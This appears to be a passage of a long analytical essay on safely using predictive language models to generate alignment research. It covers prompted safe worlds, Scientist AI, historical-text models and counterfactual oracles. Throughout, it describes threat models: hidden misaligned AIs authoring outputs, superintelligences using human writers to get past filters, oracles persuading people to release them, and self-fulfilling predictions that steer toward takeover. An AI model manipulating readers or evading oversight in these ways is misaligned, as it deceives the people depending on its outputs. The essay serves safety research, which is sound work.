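The rule compares prediction only with carrying out the same plan, even if that plan is hopeless. If Jermyn's arrangements have a one in 540 million chance of lasting 2,000 years and *n* is 0.99, prediction raises the chance of getting a genuine textbook to about one in five million. Under the rule, the user should go ahead, although they would almost always get the work of a manipulative AI. Lucassen's separate limit on unlikely requests, which takes the best alternative method into account, would rule out this request.

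Other plans are worth predicting but would be terrible to carry out. People in the predicted world only have to write the solution down, as Lucassen notes, so it doesn't matter if the plan ruins their chances of using it. A prompt can therefore reasonably include a nuclear war.

### Observing a safe world and creating one

Wentworth's objection that a prompt can't change one fact and leave the rest alone applies to all these imagined worlds. When we see people with open umbrellas, we infer that it is probably raining, even though handing out umbrellas on a dry day wouldn't make it rain. Like seeing the umbrellas, reading a report of a 2,000-year ban on AI gives us evidence about whatever caused the ban, and one possible cause is a hidden AI.

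A commenter replied that models already learn about counterfactual worlds from fiction, and that historical and mistaken texts don't describe the present world either. The commenter's view was that the user could therefore ask for a post by a researcher who has worked in a stable, research-friendly environment for 30 years. Wentworth answered that people in our world wrote all the fiction, so it can teach a model what we imagine a safer world would produce, but the user wants what people in that world would actually write.

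Wentworth thinks a model might handle a future date by extrapolating how posts change over time. But if AI is on course to take over our world, none of the training text comes from a world where it isn't. He concludes that the model can't learn how writing from such a world would differ, and that no ordinary prompt will produce it. A prompt could work if it contained a program that simulates researchers in a safe environment, but anyone who could write that program wouldn't need the language model.

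He is right about fiction, but the second argument seems too strong. The research is safe to read as long as no AI has taken over by the time somebody writes it. If our world is still safe, all the training text meets this condition. A model that is unsure what AI will do can also assign some probability to futures without a takeover, and a prompt can select those. The objection is stronger for the year 4000, because the training text contains little that would help a model predict a society that has gone 2,000 years without modern computers.

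Even a user who could change a single fact would face Wentworth's other problem, which is that if a takeover is very likely, most of the worlds that avoid one are strange. His examples include wars, asteroids, aliens who intervene because humanity's AI is about to become a problem for the rest of the galaxy, and time travel, which he thinks would be about as dangerous to ask about as advanced AI. A world destroyed by an asteroid is safer to ask about, but no one there would be left to write research. Hubinger and colleagues accept a strange world when they choose nuclear war, but they avoid this problem by specifying that researchers survive.

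A user could instead describe a world that ordinary chance events made safe. The commenter who raised the example of rainy days suggested weather that affects turnout in key districts, so that politicians who favor very strict AI regulation win. The commenter conceded that the model might treat this weather as evidence that an AI was controlling it. In the commenter's view, the approach depends on whether such events lower the probability of a malicious AI faster than they lower the probability of the whole world.

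The user could also report only the election results, which are more probable than the results and the weather together. Adding the weather helps only if an AI would have trouble arranging it. Suppose that the results have a natural probability of 5 percent and that an AI could certainly bring them about by persuading voters. The results are then 20 times as likely with the AI as without it. Now suppose that the results and the weather together have a natural probability of 1 percent, but that an AI could manage both only 5 percent of the time. The combination is only five times as likely with the AI. In this example, adding the weather makes the prompt safer, unless the AI can fake the weather reports.

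### Asking for aligned AI

As AI improves, a near future without advanced AI becomes harder to imagine. A user can instead use a report that all the major laboratories have adopted one safe method, which makes an AI author more likely to be aligned. Hubinger and colleagues give two examples, whole brain emulation, which means running a copy of a human brain as software, and imitative amplification, in which a model learns to imitate a person who can consult copies of the model.

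The user still has to choose the method, and Hubinger and colleagues don't think anyone has a good enough idea of how to align powerful AI agents. The wrong choice could even make things worse. If the laboratories all adopt one flawed method, they may all fail, whereas some of their systems may be aligned if they use different methods.

The report also has to be likely enough. Suppose that an AI is certain to write the text and has an even chance of being misaligned. Suppose also that a report of a safe method lowers this chance to 10 percent, and let *a* be 0.1 percent again. If the report has a natural probability of 10 percent, the total risk of a misaligned author is about 11 percent. If its natural probability is only 0.1 percent, the risk is 55 percent, slightly higher than the 50 percent without the report.

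Hubinger and colleagues think such a report could be especially useful when people in the predicted world are using their own predictors. Those predictors might be predicting other predictors, in a chain that ends with an AI that has its own goals. The report would give the user some control over what that last AI is like.

### Conditioning on facts

All these difficulties would be smaller if a user could condition a model on facts rather than documents. Lucassen imagines an "omniscient narrator" who could state anything about the world, such as the private thoughts of a world leader, which no website would reliably reveal. Lucassen asks whether anyone could train a model to accept such statements, but has no method for doing this.

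One way would be to edit the model's internals. If researchers could find the internal state that represents whether a misaligned AI exists, they could set it to "no" and remove the first floor. Finding that state is an example of the problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (ELK), which is how to find out what a predictor represents about the world beyond what its cameras show. The early results that encouraged Wentworth in 2022 involved much simpler facts. A model may store a landmark's location in a few places that researchers can find and change. But whether AI has taken over affects nearly everything else in the predicted world, so an incomplete edit could leave the model predicting from contradictory facts.

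Yoshua Bengio and colleagues want to build a different kind of predictor from the start. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they proposed Scientist AI, a system without goals of its own that could help human researchers, including those working on AI safety, and act as a guardrail against riskier AI agents. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in more detail and gives a mathematical argument for its safety.

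A language model predicts which words come next, whereas the main part of Scientist AI, called the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to pursue the idea, presents this as the central difference in *The Case for Scientist AI*. Before training, a program turns every source into one of two kinds of statement. Direct measurements, proven statements and the outputs of programs become facts. Nearly everything else becomes a record of who said it, where it was published and when. For example, the training data would include the fact that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward, but not the claim itself.

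Most text consists of things people said, so the Predictor could get too little practice in judging what is true. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a component called the Explainer, which proposes explanations for the data. Whenever somebody has claimed X, the Explainer has to include "X is true" among the possible explanations, and the Predictor has to estimate how probable it is that X is true. One fact can explain what many sources say, so Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to learn to rely on such facts.

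With this design, a user could in principle condition on the statement that no misaligned AI exists in 2050, whereas a prompt for a language model can offer only reports that nobody has found one. The user could also ask for the probability that a misaligned AI exists today, to measure the floor that Lucassen didn't know how to test. But Wentworth's strange worlds would remain, because conditioning on the absence of AI would still raise the Predictor's probability for whatever had prevented it.

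The Predictor outputs probabilities, so it can't write the textbook by itself. Something else, such as the Explainer, has to propose the research. For example, the Explainer might sketch a proof for the Predictor to evaluate step by step. But users would have less need for a textbook from the year 4000 if they could ask directly whether a proposed alignment method works. The answer would be based on evidence that exists now, so it couldn't include the results of experiments that nobody has run.

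Nobody has yet shown that all of this works. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the program that separates facts from claims, but they don't provide a finished algorithm. As with date tags, the method depends on accurate labels, and they suggest handling the rare errors with greater caution and checks on the data. They also assume that the Predictor will keep distinguishing facts from claims in subjects where it has seen few established facts, which is still to be tested. Users also can't get the same result by prompting an existing language model, because the design requires training on labeled statements from the beginning.

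The design also doesn't fully solve ELK. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network could contain beliefs it can't express as statements. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie, and that this is enough for safety.

The mathematical argument is about Predictors that are dangerous because they repeatedly underestimate some harm. To cause a large disaster, a Predictor would have to make many errors that all favor the same harmful outcome, and its training never rewards it for what happens after people use its predictions. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training begins, among Predictors with the same training error. The second is the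 largest factor by which training can increase that share.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the first number with a chatbot that would harm 100 users only if the Predictor wrongly approved 100 replies to each of them. If each error had an independent probability of 1 percent, the chance of all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They point out that the theorem does not assume independence. A real network's errors are unlikely to be independent, since one misconception about what harms people could produce thousands of wrong approvals. They also acknowledge that neither number can be computed directly in practice. Tests could show that dangerous Predictors are common, but tests alone could not show that they are rare.

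The argument covers a Predictor that gives a hidden malicious agent more weight than the data and the prior justify, but it doesn't show that the data and the prior are good enough to reveal every danger. If they make a hidden AI fairly likely, an accurate Predictor will report that probability, which the user can read before deciding what to ask next. A language model asked for the textbook might instead write what the hidden AI would write.

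## Models trained only on old or human-written text

Scientist AI would need a new kind of training data. Hubinger and colleagues also consider two simpler changes that keep ordinary training on text but exclude some of that text. Developers could leave out everything written after some past date, or everything written by an AI system. Both changes are meant to make a human author more plausible when a user later asks for research.

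### Predicting up to the present

Suppose a model's training text ends in 2012 and users ask it only for documents dated between then and now. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the minimum risk then depends on the probability the model gives to a misaligned AI existing in 2012, which should be far lower than the probability for today. In the invented example of a lasting worldwide ban on advanced chips, lowering that probability from one in a thousand to one in a billion cuts the risk from 99.9 to 0.1 percent.

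The real research from those years already exists, so the benefit has to come from predicting what researchers would have written if those years had gone differently. A user might supply a report dated 2013 that several governments are funding alignment research as generously as particle physics, then ask what the field had published by 2026. A second prompt could describe another history, and each would yield up to 14 years of research.

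Those 14 years still carry some risk. We know that no AI took over before 2026, but the model's training text could not establish this. If the model assigns a takeover a probability of 0.1 percent a year, the total risk over the 14 years is about 1.4 percent.

Developers could instead train on all available text and ask about an altered past, but this is a much stranger request. Hubinger and colleagues imagine giving a prompt about a nuclear war in 2020 to a model with training text up to 2022. The war would be unlikely news for a model whose text ended in 2019, but this model has two years of text that contradicts it. The model might predict the world after the war, as the user hopes, but it might also treat the prompt as fiction or as a sign that deceptive superintelligences have manipulated the past. Hubinger and colleagues consider this approach fairly dangerous unless developers understand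 well how their model handles such prompts. The results of Gao and colleagues are not encouraging, since later events such as the pandemic kept affecting the answers of models told that it was 2018.

An early cutoff avoids the contradiction but makes the model much less capable. It has less text to learn from, and its users can't build prompts from anything later than the present. The model would also lack the background for current alignment research. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, so a model trained on text up to 2012 would have to predict the invention of these systems before it could predict useful work on their safety.

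To reduce the loss of data, Hubinger and colleagues suggested using the text available in early 2023 to build datasets large and rich enough to train models far into the future. Developers could then keep using text from before AI writing became common.

The model may also treat its own existence as evidence. It can infer from being prompted that somebody built it, and Hubinger and colleagues warn that it might then predict only histories that lead to its creation. Suppose a user wants a prediction of a world without AI, so the prompt reports that governments destroyed all advanced chips in 2013. A model that ignores its own existence would predict a world with few powerful computers, but one that takes it into account might predict that a secret AI project survived the ban.

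### Removing text that AI systems wrote

The second proposal keeps recent text but removes anything an AI system wrote. The model would still train on a great deal of human writing about AI, but never on an AI's own output. Hubinger and colleagues hope that it would learn to predict only what humans write, so that when asked for a paper from a future full of AI systems, it would predict one written by a person.

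If any AI text gets past the filter, a good predictor will learn that AI text sometimes appears, rather than that it never does. Suppose that AI systems wrote 24 percent of the available pages, as on the web in August 2026, and that the filter catches 99 percent of them. About one in 320 of the remaining pages would still be AI-written, or about three million in a filtered collection of a billion.

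A leaky filter still helps. In this example it divides the odds of an AI author by 100, from about 1 in 3 to about 1 in 300, which would be enough for an ordinary blog post. But for a text that an AI is 1,000 times as likely as a human to produce, the chance of an AI author would be back at 76 percent. The AI-written pages the filter misses would also tend to be the ones that look most human. A model could learn from them that AI text gets through when nobody can tell it from a person's, and a misaligned AI trying to pass as a researcher would write that kind of text.

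Even if a filter removes all AI-written text, the model could learn either that no AI's writing ever gets into the collection or that writing in the recognizable style of 2026 chatbots never does. Both rules fit every training document, but only the first excludes text by a superintelligence that writes like a person. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody understands how models generalize such details of data collection, so developers have no reliable way to choose which rule the model learns.

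The objection they call perhaps the most fatal is that a malign superintelligence could get people to write what it wants. A filter for human authorship would correctly keep that text, because a human wrote it. This already happens in a harmless form, since some of Huang and colleagues' ideas came up in discussions with AI. Needing a willing writer makes an AI somewhat less likely to produce any particular text this way, but a system able to take over the world could presumably find one.

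A filter that removes AI-written text still leaves in every human-written story about AI takeover. The filter changes the model's predictions about who wrote a text much more than its predictions about what will happen in the world.

### Models that stop at 1930 or earlier

Filtering text by date is simpler than detecting AI-written text, because AI systems wrote almost nothing on the web before 2022. Several groups have gone back much further and trained language models only on historical text. They mostly want to study history, forecasting and how language models generalize, but their models also show how well a strict cutoff works.

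*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, the largest such model in the published comparisons. It has 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and its training data is 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The text stops at the end of 1930 because the American public domain reached only that far. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a corpus of 54 billion tokens, mainly from Harvard Library's scanned books. A team of economic historians trained the Ranke-4B models on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946.

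To check the cutoffs, Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the years 1700 to 2025 and kept 1,744 that a current Google model could explain and date correctly. They then asked each historical model what each event was and when it happened, and the Google model graded the answers. Correct answers about events before the cutoff show how much a model can recall, and correct answers about later events suggest a leak. The table includes their results for three smaller models. Unless otherwise noted, an answer counts as correct if it gives correct information that wasn't in the question, even if the year is wrong.

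| Model | Parameters | Text ends | Earlier events right | Earlier events right, with year | Later events right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 53.3% | 34.5% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 20.3% | 6.2% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | 1899 | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

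The reassuring results in the last column are partly due to the models' poor recall, which the earlier columns show. Even talkie fails on almost half of the events from before 1931, which its training text should cover many times over. A model with such poor recall will rarely reproduce what it picked up from a few stray pages. TimeCapsuleLLM shows no leaks in this test, but Luo and colleagues report that it still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google".

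Levine and colleagues found clearer leaks in their own model. They had trained a classifier to remove documents with anachronistic phrases, but an earlier version of talkie could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his legislation. The 13-billion-parameter version also contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. But The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie's answers express doubt that there will be a second world war. A model can evidently contain leaked information and still answer as if it did not, so testing it only with questions can miss the leak.

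Most leaks come from new introductions and footnotes in old books, and from wrong dates in catalogs. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's answers about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to journals and other series that began before 1913. The catalog can list every volume in a series under the year of the first. The researchers suspect that modern social values may also have leaked in, which is harder to test than a date.

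Training these models to converse with users introduces more modern influence. Levine and colleagues first fine-tuned talkie on etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old books with a regular structure. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers and trained it on conversations between Claude Opus 4.6 and talkie. They acknowledge that this affects its behavior, and the earlier version spoke in listicles after the process. Only the base model is therefore of much use as an example of a model trained without AI output. Luo and colleagues were stricter, limiting answers to words from a historical source passage and a short list of words such as "the" and "this". But they also used Claude Opus to write the first thousand questions, which people then checked.

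Almost no historical text is machine-written, so it would suit an experiment on filters that let some AI text through. Researchers could train copies of one small model on historical text with 0, 0.1, 1 and 10 percent AI text added, then give each copy the same excellent essay and measure the probability it assigns to an AI author. This would show how quickly the small model's expectation of a human author weakens as AI text is added, but not whether a much larger model would behave the same way.

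### The price of old text

Levine and colleagues measured how much the early cutoff reduced performance by training a "modern twin", with the same design and amount of computation, on present-day web text. The twin did better on standard tests, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

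Some of the remaining gap probably comes from poor transcription. Scanning software garbles old print. With the same amount of computation, a model trained on its output reached only 30 percent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. Newer software based on language models transcribes the pages more accurately, but it sometimes inserts modern facts that the training text is meant to exclude.

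A model with an old cutoff also looks weaker than it is when questioned in modern English. Luo and colleagues had about 2,000 questions rewritten in pre-1800 style from a test in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36 to 40 percent, while that of Qwen3-4B, a recent Chinese model, fell from 66 to 54 percent. The same effect would make a model do worse when a user asks it for a paper from long after its cutoff, when people write differently.

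Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as GPT-3.5. When Hubinger and colleagues requested a full alignment solution from a model of roughly that level, it produced general advice. A 2021 cutoff would reduce ability far less than a 1930 cutoff, since it would keep decades of digital text, but it would also remove much less of the risk.

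### From 1911 to general relativity

Researchers can use a model with an old cutoff to test predictions over decades without having to wait for the results. Levine and colleagues gave talkie nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and measured how improbable they were under the model. Their measure was bits per byte, the model's loss on a description divided by the description's length. If the average rises by 0.1 bits per byte, a 100-byte description becomes about a thousand (2¹⁰) times less probable.

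Talkie's surprise rose for events after 1930, most of all for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise in other historical models, but the curve for Llama 3.1, a modern model, stayed flat. The rise in the historical models began slightly before their training cutoffs, perhaps because people had not yet written much about the latest events.

These curves confirm that the models do worse after the cutoff, but are a poor measure of foresight. A description can be surprising because it mentions a television or a country that did not exist in 1930, even if the model would have rated the underlying event as plausible. The models' direct answers are not impressive either. According to The Decoder, talkie describes 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels.

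The proposals of 2022 and 2023 require something closer to producing a new idea. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could independently discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Levine and colleagues want to run similar tests on inventions from after 1930, including Sikorsky's helicopter, Carlson's photocopying process and Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. The model card *GPT-1905* describes a model suited to a test on an earlier discovery, special relativity. The model has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on about 40 billion tokens of text from before 1905, which include Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron but nothing on special relativity.

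Leaks from journals are a serious problem for these tests. *Nature* began in 1869 and covered the 1919 eclipse observations that made general relativity famous. If a library lists a 1919 volume under 1869, general relativity gets into the 1911 model's training text, and the model may recall the theory instead of rediscovering it.

The person writing the prompt can also give away the answer. Einstein had argued since 1907 that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. If the prompt tells the model to build a theory on this principle, its writer has already made one of the most important choices, and what remains is mostly difficult mathematics. A good test would start with no hints, add them one at a time, and record how many the model needs. Nobody can give such hints for alignment, because nobody knows which principle to start from.

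Current models would almost certainly fail. On a set of hard school science questions, most with four possible answers, Qwen3-4B scored 51.6 percent, talkie scored 35.6 percent, and TypewriterLM scored 27.9 percent, barely better than guessing. A failure by such weak models would be little evidence of how stronger ones would do.

The only test of new ability with results so far is more modest. Levine and colleagues showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each problem. The models did far worse than those trained on the web, but they improved slowly and steadily with size. All the correct programs were single simple lines or small changes to an example. In the best case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the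 decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This required a real but very small inference, that decoding reverses encoding.

### Predicting next year's papers

Researchers have also tested current models, which are far more capable, on work published soon after the literature they were given. In *PreScience*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) came closest to Jermyn's plan of generating the next years of the Alignment Forum. They collected 98,000 recent papers on AI, along with their authors' earlier publications and the works they cite, 502,000 papers in all. They split the problem of predicting a paper into tasks, such as predicting who will work together, which earlier work they will build on and what they will contribute. Then they combined models for these tasks to generate 12 months of imaginary research.

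The imaginary papers were systematically less diverse and less novel than the ones people wrote in the same period. Any particular surprising paper is improbable, but a year of research is almost certain to contain some, so a model that sampled future papers with the right probabilities would produce about as many surprising papers as people do. These systems apparently produced typical papers too often, which is bad for the proposal because a user who wants help with an unsolved problem is hoping for an unusual paper.

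Predicting a field's direction is also hard to score. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models a research community's literature up to a certain date and asked for an ordered list of up to five ideas. Another model then judged whether later papers had carried them out. Over 624 such episodes on 52 topics, all four models tested made better forecasts when they worked from a summary of the earlier literature than when they were asked directly.

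The older and smaller Qwen2.5 scored higher than GPT-4.1, which is a reason to doubt the scores. Li and colleagues assessed the ideas without reference to what happened later and found that Qwen2.5's were broader. A vague idea is easier to fulfill. For example, "better ways to test language models" will come true every year, but it doesn't save anyone any work. Li and colleagues could not determine how much of Qwen2.5's lead is due to its broader ideas.

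A research paper also contains results, and models are poor at predicting those without doing the experiment. In *SciPredict* (2026), models predicted the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences with 14 to 26 percent accuracy, compared with about 20 percent for human experts. If an imagined paper from 2050 relies on five experiments, and the model has an independent 26 percent chance of getting each result right, all five will be right in about one of every 840 such papers.

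The experts' accuracy rose from about 5 percent on outcomes they considered unpredictable without an experiment to about 80 percent on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20 percent at every level of confidence. A reader of a predicted paper therefore could not use the model's confidence to decide which results were worth checking.

Models do much better if the prompt contains real measurements. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) tested five language models on six datasets released after the models' training cutoffs. Three came from new experiments and three from bike-share and bus records of June 2026. With 100 examples from the dataset, the models explained between 76 and 90 percent of the variation in the remaining values, compared with 83 to 85 percent for the best three conventional statistical methods. The bike and bus services had published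 similar data for years, so only the experimental datasets test genuinely new material. A request for future research can't include 100 measurements from an experiment, because the experiment hasn't been run yet.

Comparing research ideas may be easier than predicting what will happen to a single one. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained small models to predict which of several ideas in language processing would perform better on public leaderboards. These models matched or outperformed much larger general models. Such a model could rank a hundred predicted papers so that people read only the most promising, though the paper does not test whether this helps anyone do research. Training one for alignment would be difficult because the method needs many past ideas with agreed scores.

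## Predictions that change the research they predict

Suppose an alignment team asks a model in January for the papers the team will publish by December. One predicted paper reports that a method the team was about to try fails after eight months of work. The team reads this and drops the method, which makes the prediction false because the paper is never written. Another predicted paper reports success with a second method. The team puts four more people on that method because of the prediction, which helps it publish a very similar paper.

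*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, calls a prediction performative if it can change the outcome it predicts. This can be useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want the predictions to lead to action that makes them false. Predictions that come true because people read them are more worrying, since several different predictions may each be able to come true this way, and something has to determine which one the model gives.

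### Several answers that would all come true

A prediction is a fixed point if it stays true once people have read it. For the probability *p* of some event, this means

P(event | people read the answer *p*) = *p*.

Hubinger and colleagues describe a model trained on past stock prices and news. Its users trade on its forecast of next year's price. If it predicts a decline, they sell, and the price declines. Most of them would rather see the price rise, but anyone who expects a fall is still better off selling. If the model predicted a rise, people would buy, and that forecast could come true too.

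*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) describes a founder who asks for the probability that her startup will succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. An answer of 10 percent discourages everyone and so proves right. Answers of 90 percent and 80 percent would also be right, though the 80 percent answer is unstable.

A model that chose among these answers by their expected accuracy would choose badly. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a correct probability *p* has an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.16 for 80 percent and 0.09 for both 10 and 90 percent. The model would therefore avoid the 80 percent answer but have no reason to prefer a startup with a 90 percent chance of success to one with a 10 percent chance.

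A request for a paper can have far more fixed points than this. If the team usually just lightly edits and publishes the model's drafts, almost any draft the team would accept is a prediction that comes true.

Hubinger and colleagues worry that a model selecting for accuracy would steer towards predictable futures, noting that live humans are harder to predict than dead ones. Readers offer some protection, because they won't knowingly carry out a plan that the model predicts will end badly. But the predicted future only has to look good to them, and people judge distant, complicated futures poorly. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein are a little less worried in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023), because a prediction only needs to look good enough for people to go along with it, and the model gains nothing by making it look better.

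### What past text teaches about influence

A model's predictions couldn't influence the text it trained on, because people had already written it. Training therefore neither rewards nor penalizes the model for taking its influence into account. Whether it does so once people start acting on its predictions depends on how it generalizes from that text, which includes plenty of human reasoning about the effects of forecasts.

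According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), a model could start choosing self-fulfilling predictions if it had learned to search through candidate answers and compare their expected scores. Hudson and Treutlein think a model is more likely to learn to report its estimates truthfully. Both policies need the estimates, but a score-seeking model also has to do further calculations that don't improve its score during training. A truthful model would still have to settle on one of the startup's three answers, but it wouldn't do so by looking for the most predictable future.

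Nobody seems to have published an experiment on which of these policies language models learn. The work from 2025 and 2026 is mostly theory and surveys, so the evidence for this danger is still theoretical. As a first test, researchers could tell a model how the startup's prospects depend on the published figure, then compare its answers when told that investors will read them with its answers when told that nobody will. This would show whether the model accounts for its influence when the prompt describes it, but not whether it would do so without being told.

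### Leaving the answer unread

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to remove the incentive. In this literature, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. As a worst case, they assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, seeks reward and could write an answer that persuades people to release it.

In their design, a random draw occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everyone. A program then waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for its accuracy. The rest of the time, people switch the oracle off with no reward and only then read the answer. The reward is

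*R* = *I* × *S*,

where *S* is the accuracy score and *I* is 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 if it isn't. Since the oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, its best answer is what would happen in that case. Armstrong and O'Rourke call it a counterfactual oracle.

One experiment tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. The network learned to predict almost perfectly what companies would earn if nobody read its predictions and, as intended, remained wrong about what they earned when people did.

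The fixed point for this company is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. If the developers had kept retraining the network on profits that its published predictions had affected, its answers would have gone from 6 to 7.8, 8.9 and 9.5, and on toward 10.5. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) describes the general result that, under suitable conditions, repeated retraining approaches a fixed point even if nobody models how predictions affect the world. It applies the theory to language models that learn from data their own use has shaped. Retraining can therefore lead a model to a self-fulfilling prediction even if the model does not search for one. If there is only one fixed point, though, the model cannot steer the outcome by choosing among several.

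Language models predict text and need not seek rewards, but in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, Armstrong (2019) concluded that the method also works for a plain sequence predictor. He also held a contest for the best questions to ask an oracle. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, the best entries for the counterfactual oracle asked what people would have achieved if they had done difficult work themselves, and Wei Dai won the prize.

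Wei Dai suggested asking a language model for the best future posts on the Alignment Forum. A team could request next year's ten best posts and draw a random number from 1 to 100. If the number is 1, a computer seals the answer, compares it with the actual top posts a year later and trains the model on the result. Otherwise, the team reads the answer immediately. With 100 requests a year, the model would get about one training example a year, so training would be very slow.

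Hubinger and colleagues adapt the idea to a model that is already trained. The team makes the same commitment, and the prompt states that the draw required everyone to ignore the model's answer. Without the draw, the prompt would have to describe people ignoring a powerful predictor for no reason. That is so unlikely that the model might attribute it to a takeover by a deceptive AI.

Heitzig objects to counterfactual questions in general, because a prediction that assumes nobody reads it describes the wrong world once someone does. This is a serious problem for a forecast, but much less of one for a research paper. A team that asks for a paper wants to know what its members would have written after a year of unaided work, and a proof in that paper is just as valid if they read it a year early. Hudson and Treutlein similarly argue that a world without AI systems could still produce useful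 alignment research, but not good policies for delaying advanced AI.

### Rigged draws and other readers

The first weakness of the prompted version is that the model gets only a report of the draw. A hidden AI could have tampered with the random number generator or tricked people into using a fake one. Suppose the model assigns a 0.1 percent chance to a hidden AI that would make sure the answer goes unread. If the draw leaves one answer in 100 unread, a report that this answer will go unread raises that chance to about 9 percent. If the team flips a coin instead, the chance rises to only 0.2 percent, but the team has to throw away half its answers.

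The second weakness is that people who can't read one model's answer can ask another model. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking a second oracle the same question after the draw has hidden the first answer. Rephrasing the question can also reveal the hidden answer. Hudson and Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle answers on the assumption that nobody will read its own answer but people will read the other's. The only pair of answers that fits both assumptions is a fixed point, so the predictions are self-fulfilling again even though each company followed the rules.

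The contest participant cousin_it won $150 for finding a worse version, the "bucket chain". Suppose a misaligned AI would take over during the year an oracle is predicting. If the answer stays hidden, this AI controls the outcome and can make the answer come true. It could do so only for answers that would have led people to build it sooner if they had read them. A reward-seeking oracle would therefore have a reason to write such answers. If an earlier oracle's prediction period overlaps with the new takeover date, the same thing can happen again, and the takeover moves earlier each time. The chain works only if a misaligned AI would have appeared anyway. It breaks if everyone agrees on a date that no oracle's prediction may cover, but that would require worldwide cooperation from people with good reasons to cheat.

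Similar models may also reason alike. If two copies of a model always give the same answer to the same prompt, and people read only one of them, the unread copy's answer still reveals what people will read. A model that took this into account could choose an answer that makes both copies' predictions come true when people read it. This can happen between models that only had similar training, and even when the model is predicting a past in which it didn't exist. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that hiding one model's output isn't enough and that the predicted world should contain no powerful AI.

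### Consequence-blindness

It would be simpler if a model ignored its own influence. Hudson and Treutlein call an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores any relation between its prediction and the world when choosing what to predict. From its point of view, the rest of the world is then fixed and there is only one correct answer.

This is stricter than asking the model about a world where nobody reads the answer. Hudson and Treutlein compare a model asked that way to a person asked who would win a fight between Harry Potter and Superman. The fight is fictional, but the person may choose the answer that most impresses their friends. Similarly, a model asked to predict a paper that nobody reads could still slant it to influence its real readers.

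A full definition would have to cover every way a prediction can affect its own outcome, and Hubinger and colleagues doubt that anyone could list them all. Readers can act on the prediction, other AI systems can anticipate it, and similar models can give matching answers. It can also change which questions people ask next. A myopic model, which treats each prediction in isolation, ignores that last effect but may still choose a prediction that makes itself true.

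Training a model to ignore the effects of its own predictions is also difficult, because a model that ignores them and one that considers them make the same predictions on historical text. Hiding some of the model's answers at random helps, but only if nothing about the hidden answers leaks out. Developers could try to keep a model from finding out that it exists, but Hudson and Treutlein point out that it might infer this simply from the fact that machines can make predictions.

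Bengio and colleagues define a related property, consequence-invariance, for Scientist AI. It requires that the Predictor stay the same when futures that are interchangeable in every respect that should matter to a prediction are swapped, so the Predictor can't favor one of them over another. Heitzig explains that the training also treats the Predictor's published output as set from outside, so the output isn't evidence about the world. This gives a single answer, but the choice between several self-consistent outputs can reappear in the separate component that selects which output to release. Bengio and colleagues want that component to follow written criteria that people can audit.

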